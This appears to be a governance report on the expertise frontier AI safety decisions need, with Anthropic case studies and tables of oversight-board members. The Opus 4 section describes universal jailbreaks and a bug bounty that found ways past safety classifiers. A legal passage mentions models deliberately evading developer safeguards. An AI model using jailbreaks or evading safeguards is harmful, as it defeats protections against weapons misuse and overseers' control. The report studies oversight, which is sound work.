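# Which Kinds of Expertise Frontier AI Safety Decisions Require, and Who Holds Them

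## What is a frontier AI safety decision, and what counts as expertise in making it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' skills can be used for good or harm. For example, a skill that helps a laboratory plan an experiment may also help someone plan a biological weapon. So before a company trains, releases or changes a frontier model, someone has to make frontier AI safety decisions, which are judgements about whether the model is safe enough and what protections it needs.

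The companies wrote most of the rules for these decisions themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to publish how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that had published such a document by December 2025. The documents' names vary, but this report calls them all "safety frameworks". Laws cover some of the same matters. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer the most advanced models, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. California has its own law, SB 53.

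### Six kinds of decision

Most frameworks start from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is the point where a model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for a model that significantly helps people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree. It has another for a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new kinds of weapon, compared with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Whoever writes a threshold has to choose each of these terms. Setting one at the undergraduate level assumes that undergraduates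 are held back by a lack of know-how, and people who have worked with pathogens are best placed to judge whether that is true.

The company must then judge whether a given model has crossed the threshold, using evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A model may fail an evaluation because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and METR found a commitment to it in only seven of the twelve frameworks. Even a well-run test may not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if, among other things, the pace of AI progress doubles and it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The company also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will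 settle such questions.

If the model is over the threshold, someone has to judge whether the safeguards suffice. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse or misbehaviour, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access, and all twelve frameworks include some. For models that could help novices make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through the product or a stolen copy of the model. Because this is an argument rather than a score, checking it requires someone competent to find its flaws.

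Developers also have to decide how much to spend on protecting model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the company's filters. The right amount of spending depends on the expected attacker. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines one class of attacker as about ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the target and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Defending against them is different from defending against a national intelligence service. California also requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect the weights of unreleased models, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

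All this feeds into the decision that outsiders notice, which is whether to release a model, hold it back, or give only some people access. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The European code breaks the decision into steps, which the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists in order. A company identifies the risks from its model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again.

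After releasing a model, a company must decide quickly whether an event counts as an incident and whom to tell. The European Commission's code gives companies two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The events that developers there must report include a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Applying that clause takes knowledge of how models behave as well as legal knowledge, because someone has to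 judge whether the model acted deliberately.

### Who can order, advise or publish

An oversight body is any board, committee, trust, institute or auditor with a formal role in one of these decisions. These bodies fall into three groups with very different powers.

Bodies inside or attached to the companies can give orders, including, at least on paper, an order to stop a release, though a board may have less of this power than its title suggests. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the risk report, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, and the board and an outside trust receive the documents afterwards. The board and trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose much of the risk.

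Government institutes mostly test and advise. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprints, the experts who chaired the drafting of the European code praised Britain's AI Security Institute for hiring technical staff from the leading companies, although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They thought the European Commission's AI Office, which does have rules to enforce, was badly understaffed.

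Outside auditors and evaluators influence safety decisions mainly by publishing their reviews. METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of the company, but cannot delay a release by disagreeing with it. The policy requires a full external review only when a model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out a great deal. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the "highly capable" condition a very high bar. In other cases, the company must arrange a public or private review if its outside trust asks for one.

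These differences affect how useful an expert can be. A virologist at an institute that can only advise is useful only if someone at the company can understand the advice and chooses to act on it.

### Five kinds of expertise

The knowledge that these decisions call for falls into five kinds. The borders are rough and one person can hold several.

| Kind | What it consists of | Work that would show it |
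|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning | Working knowledge of how to train, test and change models | Building or evaluating models as a researcher or engineer |
| Security | Working knowledge of how to attack and defend computer systems and secrets | Penetration testing, running a company's cyber defence |
| Domain | Working knowledge of the field in which harm would occur | Research or practice in virology, psychiatry or cryptography, as the case requires |
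| Legal | Working knowledge of the statutes, contracts and duties that bind a decision | Practising law, judging, drafting regulation |
| Governance | Experience of running boards, regulated industries, public agencies or crises | Serving as a company director, regulator or agency head |

Domain expertise is awkward because the kind needed changes with the harm. A committee well equipped to think about pathogens may have nobody who has ever treated a suicidal patient. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans also argue against treating eminence in one field as competence in another. Their 2002 paper, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, holds that scientists have "nothing special to offer" on technical decisions outside their own specialism, and places them there with ordinary citizens. That seems too strong for neighbouring fields, since a good statistician can spot a bad trial in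 almost any subject, but it is a sound warning about distant ones. A celebrated machine-learning researcher, for example, has no particular standing on how hard it is to grow a virus.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

No committee could include a practitioner of every field, so it matters a lot how well someone can understand a field without practicing it. Collins and Evans distinguish three levels: no expertise, interactional expertise and contributory expertise. People with interactional expertise can hold an interesting technical conversation with those who do the work, but can't do it themselves. People with contributory expertise can contribute to the field, for example by running experiments, writing exploits or training models.

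People can have contributory expertise without formal qualifications. Collins and Evans took their main example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific training certificates, but they had long experience of grazing sheep near a nuclear plant and knew how rainwater and sheep behave on those hills. The ministry's scientists needed this knowledge and in some respects lacked it.

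The idea of interactional expertise goes back to older debates about artificial intelligence and the sociology of knowledge, but the term came out of Collins's years of fieldwork among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In 2000 he had an argument with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of it. Barish held that the new four-kilometre instruments needed only the noise level that a 40-metre prototype had already reached, because the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration that the large machines would use. It had not. When Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration, Barish answered "Of course", though he considered such noise a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental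 obstacle. Collins could not have built any part of the machine, but he knew enough to ask these questions. A company director who asks whether the evaluators tested a model with the same tools and settings that customers will get is asking a very good question of the same kind.

Collins and Evans consider interactional expertise one of the main resources of people who manage technical projects, and necessary for peer reviewers. They extend the point to committee discussions, which is somewhat encouraging for boards. But they insist that this expertise is hard to get, and they object to a "lite" version in which people claim it merely by using the term. It comes from long immersion in a community's talk, and they suggest, though this still needs testing, that it fades without continued contact with practitioners. They also note that a clear exposition can leave readers feeling that they understand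 a science when they do not, which is a risk with board papers too.

How much expertise a person can gain through talk alone is an open question. Collins and Evans propose, as a deliberately bold conjecture, that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in such a test after nearly a decade in the field, but the organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove stylistic giveaways. Oversight needs only the more modest claim that a person can learn, over years, to question evaluators well without being able to run the evaluation.

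### Questions that science cannot answer

These bodies decide some questions that no kind of expert can answer. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" when they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them.

His first example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses had found that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. To detect so small a rise directly, at 95 per cent confidence, one would need about eight billion mice. Reactor accidents were another case. Engineers could combine the failure rates of components and arrive at, say, one catastrophe per reactor in ten million years, but they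 could not prove that they had thought of every way to fail. To check the figure by experience someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. (Even that would be a poor check, since the expected number of accidents over the whole period is one.)

Weinberg identified three reasons science may be unable to answer a question. The necessary experiment may be impossibly expensive, as with the mice. The subject may be too variable, as when predicting what a particular person will do. Or the question may be about what is valuable, which no measurement can decide. All three apply to AI safety. Nobody can directly measure how many more biological attacks a model would cause, so researchers can only give volunteers harmless proxy tasks and extrapolate. Predicting whether a particular group will attempt an attack means predicting what particular people will do. Whether the resulting risk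 is acceptable is a value judgment, even when many measurements inform it.

Acceptable risk is the important case because the frameworks centre on it. Under the European code, each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether the risks from its models are acceptable. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits". A virologist can help estimate how large a risk is, but how much risk the public should bear, and in exchange for what, is not a question of virology. Weinberg saw the same thing with nuclear reactors. Soviet engineers for a long time built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells because they did not think the accident that a shell guards against was credible, while American practice required more protection. Weinberg thought the American approach was better and gave some of the credit to public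 argument, though he acknowledged that one could also credit an influential advisory committee on reactor safety.

He advised answering everything science can answer first, then taking the remaining questions to politics or to a formal hearing where opposing sides can question each other. Scientists have a special duty there to say where the science stops, which is hard for people with a position to defend.

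A letter to the journal that published Weinberg's article, printed under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is important for AI because safety decisions involve both kinds. Which tests would reveal a dangerous ability is largely a question that science cannot answer yet, and better machine-learning expertise should help with it. Adding experts will not settle how much danger to accept, so the case for including more people in that decision rests on who has a right to be heard. Collins and Evans likewise distinguish the rights that come from expertise from those that come from being affected.

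### A rule for deciding who holds what

Comparing one body with another requires applying the same test to every member. A person counts as holding a kind of expertise if the public record shows that they did that kind of work professionally. A professor of virology counts under domain expertise for biological risks, but investing in a virology company is not enough. Speeches, board seats at technology firms and an interest in AI do not count towards machine-learning expertise, though the board seats do count towards governance expertise. Because the test is based on work rather than certificates, the Cumbrian farmers would pass it if there were a public record of what they did.

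The rule is crude. It wrongly includes some people and excludes others, because a biography shows a person's career but not what they know today. Someone who trained neural networks fifteen years ago and has managed people since will count, perhaps wrongly. Someone who has spent a decade in close conversation with security engineers will not count under security, although by Collins and Evans's account that person may ask better questions than a lapsed practitioner. The rule can also miss people who worked in intelligence agencies, since their careers may leave little public trace.

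A more serious limit is that committees can rely on the knowledge of people who aren't members. At Anthropic, the specialists who draft the risk report are not the people who approve it. The European code requires companies to give those responsible for managing risk adequate resources, which include access to information and knowledge according to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a guide from the security professionals' association ASIS International. A board with no virologist may have had an excellent briefing from three of them, and having one as a member doesn't guarantee that the board asked for their advice. A gap in the membership is therefore a reason to find out who briefed the committee, but it doesn't by itself show that a bad decision came from ignorance.

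## What knowledge does a single release or disclosure decision draw on?

Three decisions by Anthropic are publicly documented in enough detail to show what a board's briefing has to contain. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against biological misuse. In April 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. In November 2026 it published a new attack, found by its own models, on a family of encryption methods.

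### What Anthropic feared from Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections combined safeguards against misuse with security against theft of model weights. The main account of how Anthropic came to apply them is the company's own report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

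Anthropic needed a threat model, an account of who might attempt an attack, what steps they would have to complete and where an AI model could help. It consulted people with long experience in biosecurity from the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation SecureBio and elsewhere, some of them at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. From these discussions, the company concluded that making a biological weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. It also concluded that a model would help mostly through repeated conversations over a long period.

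Biosecurity specialists concluded that an attacker would need help repeatedly, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that reliably get past a model's protections. It did not try to hide the chemical formula of sarin, which anyone can look up. If a single answer could do the damage, a filter would have to catch every leak. Engineers could not have chosen to focus on universal jailbreaks without the specialists, and if the specialists were wrong, even an excellent filter would guard against the wrong thing.

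Outsiders can't check the threat model because Anthropic withheld the details to avoid encouraging attempts. The company also acknowledged uncertainties, including how long someone would need access to a model to benefit from it and how many people might try. A virologist can help with the question about access, and terrorism researchers can help estimate how many people might try.

### Measuring what the model adds

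The next question was how much Claude Opus 4 could help. It did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some test tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Specialists also red-teamed the model, probing it for dangerous help as an attacker would. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Only someone who has done laboratory work can make that judgement well, because it depends on knowing which parts of an answer would save a laboratory worker time. The judgement is also hard to audit, because a tester who has become better at questioning models may credit the improvement to the model.

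Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Opus 4, made smaller gains, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 protections. A conclusion about one model in a generation therefore may not apply to the others.

Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives a person compared with other available help. Measuring it directly requires a trial with human participants rather than test scores. Two such trials appeared in February 2026, well after the decision, and they show how much the results depend on the trial's design.

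Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks to do on a computer. Some novices could use large language models, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

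The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Anyone who uses such a trial to measure a model's full ability will therefore underestimate that ability, and the problem grows as models outdo their testers. Elicitation is mainly a machine-learning skill. A biologist who watches a volunteer get a poor answer may not know that a different prompt would have produced a good one.

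The other trial took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study that randomly assigned novices to a group with language models or a group with the internet. The volunteers attempted five tasks that together represent a workflow in reverse genetics, which means producing a living organism or virus from a known genetic sequence. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, equipped for moderately hazardous organisms. Such a trial is much more expensive than a computer test, but it also tests manual skill. Someone can answer every question about growing cells correctly and still contaminate the dish. So the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found does not imply a fourfold gain in laboratory work, let alone four times as many attacks.

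The laboratory trial drew on several professions. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. A research ethics board approved the protocol. The trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

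It was a superiority trial, designed to find out whether one group did better than the other. But a company trying to rule out a dangerous level of uplift needs to know how large an uplift the trial could have missed. Suppose that 5 of 50 people finish the work with a model and 5 of 50 finish without one. The measured uplift is zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from about 0.3 to 3.2, so the model might still triple a novice's chances. A director who heard only that "the trial found no difference" could draw a badly wrong conclusion, and so could a virologist who had never run a trial. Both would need statistics, which does not fit neatly into any of the five kinds of expertise. Some machine-learning researchers know it, and so do people who test drugs.

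### Filters, locks and the final call

Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful biology. To train them, the company described three groups of uses (prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly permissible) and generated artificial examples of each. This takes a biologist to tell a vaccine researcher's question from a weapon-maker's, and a machine-learning engineer to train a classifier to do the same.

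Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty with the security firm HackerOne, paying outsiders who could get past the classifiers. The bounty and other red-teaming turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had found effective fixes. Some jailbreaks also make the model much less capable, so testing requires both someone skilled at breaking models to find them and a biologist to judge whether the resulting answers are useful enough to be dangerous. The policy required that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to extract seriously dangerous help consistently, but it did not specify how many hours of testing would show this or what score would count as failure.

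Much of the work of securing the weights requires only security specialists. Anthropic considered six routes of attack, from stealing employees' passwords to corrupting the software it buys, and added more than 100 new controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Since the weights are very large files, this gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy. Outside auditors suggested important improvements to an early design. Under the policy, 5 to 10 per cent of staff were expected to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent, including "security-adjacent" roles.

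Choosing which attackers to defend against took more than security expertise. ASL-3 did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. Judging that takes knowledge of weapons programmes. The standard also left out "sophisticated insiders", a phrase that could easily mislead a board because the policy's definition covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, whether or not they have unusual skill.

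After all this work, Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might return to the older protections if later tests allowed. It concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up.

No specialist could settle that last step, because it depended on who should bear the burden of proof. A developer could release a model without extra protections until tests show it is dangerous, or keep the protections on until tests show it is safe. In this case, caution had fairly minor drawbacks. The classifiers used somewhat more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic had also started building the protections before it knew whether it would need them. With the same evidence, the decision would have been much harder if the only available precaution had been to cancel the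 launch.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the programme as "differential access" limited to a few major technology companies.

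Judging the restriction requires knowing how big the jump in ability was. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. A serious attack needs both skills, and the evidence for each was very different.

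For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. People who had thought the two models equal were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

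Even determining the maximum possible score takes some security knowledge. In one benchmark, models try to use each of 898 real flaws to run their own code on the target system. Its makers estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as a perfect result. A reader who assumed the maximum was 100 per cent would greatly underestimate how close the models were to the best possible score.

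The evidence on how well the model finds flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in model credits, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they were searching much harder. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, however, rated it as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, so the practical gain was unclear.

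Britain's AI Security Institute reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit. This gap matters a great deal for a release decision, because a model that can break only into weakly defended networks threatens a small hospital more than a large bank.

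Outside specialists had trouble checking any of this. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected hype and complained that others could not evaluate the model. The sceptic reasonably asked how much humans had helped and under what conditions the model had found the flaws, but the restriction made these questions harder to answer. Epoch AI's review came two months after the decision and used evidence that did not exist in April. It can therefore be used to test Anthropic's claim about the jump in ability, but not to show what the company knew at the time.

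Deciding who should have access also takes more than a measurement of the model's ability. Epoch AI expected that wide availability would force people to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Whether they could depends on how quickly ordinary organisations install updates, and people who run computer systems know more about that than people who build models. Early access also gives the few chosen companies an advantage, so choosing them is a question of fairness as well as security.

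### The lattice results and the panel that assessed them

The November 2026 decision was about publishing a quantum algorithm that unreleased Claude models had found. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are US government standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them more efficient but may also give attackers more to exploit. The algorithm attacks certain structured-lattice problems and, for very large versions of them, is much faster than any other known method.

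Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in July, when it reported that Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. This time, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published on 30 November. In the days before publication, rumours spread that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects the internet.

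A computer can check that a proof is correct, but as Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, pointed out, a verified proof does not by itself establish what the result means for security. The assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, shows how large the gap can be. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack's running time, leaving out smaller factors, is

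$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* is the number of blocks and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, this increases far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing *k*. The theorem therefore describes a way of scaling up the systems that the standards do not use.

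The multiplier in the exponent also matters. With *n* = 256 and logarithms to base 2, *n* raised to the power log *n* is 2<sup>64</sup>, a number of operations that sounds almost feasible. If the exponent also contains a multiplier *c*, the number becomes 2<sup>64*c*</sup>, which exceeds 2<sup>1000</sup> once *c* is above about 16. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Previously known attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical.

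The July attack on HAWK, by contrast, was less dramatic in theory because it still took exponential time. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that it cut the estimated work of recovering a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 275 billion. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Someone who knew only how to rank algorithms by their growth rates would have worried about the wrong attack.

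It is only partly clear who convened CIRG. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that academic and industry cryptographers set it up. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, drew public attention to it and then clarified that it was independent and not an Anthropic group. Its website did not explain how it chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority. Anthropic had sent its drafts to several of the group's members.

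The 21 members listed by CIRG include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT. They serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, and a few list companies such as IBM. The best-qualified people are sometimes judging work that builds on their own. A post on the cr.yp.to blog criticises two members, Chris Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky, for using an assumption that the post treats as unreliable to support the security of some structured systems. This is a reason to want some members who have no stake in the older work, though it is not evidence of bias in the panel's statement, which warned that the attack would probably improve in the near future.

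Anthropic had tested its method and reached much the same conclusion about the immediate danger, judging that the method could not become a real-world threat. The panel was better placed to say what the whole field should do, and people had more reason to believe its reassurance than the company's. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level each application can support, and combine systems based on different mathematics. It also urged NIST, the US standards agency, to standardise more alternatives.

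Anthropic reported that it had found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, but the value of that result depends on how hard it looked, which only Anthropic could know. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. The panel was independent of Anthropic, but it relied partly on AI models to estimate the resources the attack would need.

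### Which steps need which expertise

The table gives a judgement of the expertise needed at each step, based on these three decisions. "Main" marks knowledge that is essential to judging the step properly, and "some" marks knowledge that would help. The legal column is the least certain, because the published accounts contain little about legal advice.

| Step | Machine-learning | Security | Domain | Legal | Governance |
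|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling for biological weapons | Some | | Main | | |
| Expert red-teaming | Some | | Main | | |
| Elicitation | Main | | Some | | |
| Uplift trials (also need statistics) | Main | | Main | Some | |
| Testing misuse safeguards | Main | Some | Main | | |
| Choosing which thieves to defend weights against | | Main | Main | | Some |
| Building protections for weights | Some | Main | | | |
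| Measuring hacking ability | Main | Main | | | |
| Choosing who gets a restricted model | Some | Main | | Some | Main |
| Estimating what an attack on encryption costs | | Some | Main | | |
| Timing and explaining a disclosure | | Main | Main | Some | Main |
| Deciding under remaining uncertainty | Some | Some | Some | Some | Main |

A single good specialist could judge some of these steps. For example, a cryptographer can estimate the cost of an attack, and a security engineer can inspect most protections for model weights. But no single specialist can judge an uplift trial, a test of misuse safeguards, the choice of which thieves to defend against, a measurement of hacking ability, the choice of who gets a restricted model, or the timing of a disclosure. The final decision requires everyone's findings and someone with the authority to choose how much risk to accept.

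Mistakes are especially easy to miss when one specialist's conclusion becomes another's starting assumption. The engineers who built the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 relied on the biosecurity experts' conclusion that attackers would need long conversations, and the security team's list of attackers depended on a judgment about what states could already do without the model. If either assumption was wrong, the team relying on it could have done its own work perfectly and still reached the wrong answer, unless someone understood both fields well enough to question the assumption.

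## Who sits on the bodies that can stop a release at AI companies?

At every company that builds frontier models, a few people make the final decision on a release, usually after reading what specialists have written for them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of their names, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish much less.

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of its safety framework) decide whether to release a model. A seven-seat board oversees them, and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board.

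The table applies the test of professional work to each person. Governance expertise here means having headed a company, charity, public agency or university faculty, or having sat on the governing body of another organisation. A seat on the body itself doesn't count, because every member would then pass. The last column gives the date of the public record that shows the person in the post.

| Person | Career | Machine-learning | Security | Domain | Legal | Governance | Date |
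|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee** | | | | | | | |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department | Yes | | | | | Sept 2026 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora | | | | | Yes | Sept 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | General who led US Cyber Command | | Yes | | | Yes | Nov 2025 |
| Nicole Seligman | General counsel of Sony | | | | Yes | Yes | Sept 2024 |
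| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and US government adviser | Yes | | | | Yes | Sept 2026 |
| **Anthropic, board** | | | | | | | |
| Dario Amodei (chief executive) | AI researcher and co-founder | Yes | | | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | President and co-founder | | | | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor | | | | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | | | | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
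| Chris Liddell | Finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, White House official | | | | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician, chief executive of Novartis | | | Medicine | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Vacant since May 2026 | | | | | | | Oct 2026 |
| **Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust** | | | | | | | |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | | | Global health | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
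| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | | | National security | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Chairman of the US Federal Reserve | | | Economics | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard dean of science | | | Defence science | | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Vacant since August 2026 | | | | | | | Oct 2026 |
| **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer** | | | | | | | |
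| Jared Kaplan | Physicist turned AI researcher, co-founder | Yes | | | | | Oct 2024 |

Of the sixteen people, fourteen have expertise in governance, four in machine learning, one in security and one in law. Five know a field in which AI might do harm, but none of them is a virologist, psychiatrist or cryptographer.

A few of the classifications are debatable. Kolter has published research on breaking the safeguards of language models, which counts here as machine learning although it is close to security work. Dario Amodei's research in biophysics, which he did before he turned to AI, doesn't count as expertise on biological weapons because it is too far from pathogens.

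### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls the company that makes ChatGPT. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the charity's board, but it also oversees the company.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the committee's members. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee the same year. O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025) still reported four members in November 2025 and named Kolter and Nakasone. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining and that Kolter remained chair, but it did not list the other members. There is good evidence, then, that Kolter still serves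 and fairly recent evidence that Nakasone does. D'Angelo and Seligman have probably stayed, since the number of members was unchanged in 2025, but neither later account names them. If all four have stayed, the committee now has five members.

Accounts of the committee's formal power differ. OpenAI gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until someone has dealt with the safety concerns. O'Brien wrote that it can halt a release it finds unsafe, while Kolter told him that members can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Fortune (2026) called the power a veto. The differences matter because a company can turn down a request, and if the committee needs the full board's support, three or four generalist directors could matter more than Kolter.

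Outsiders don't know which description is closest in practice, because Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. If the committee never used its power, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had seen only safe models, settled its objections quietly with staff before a formal vote, or deferred to management every time.

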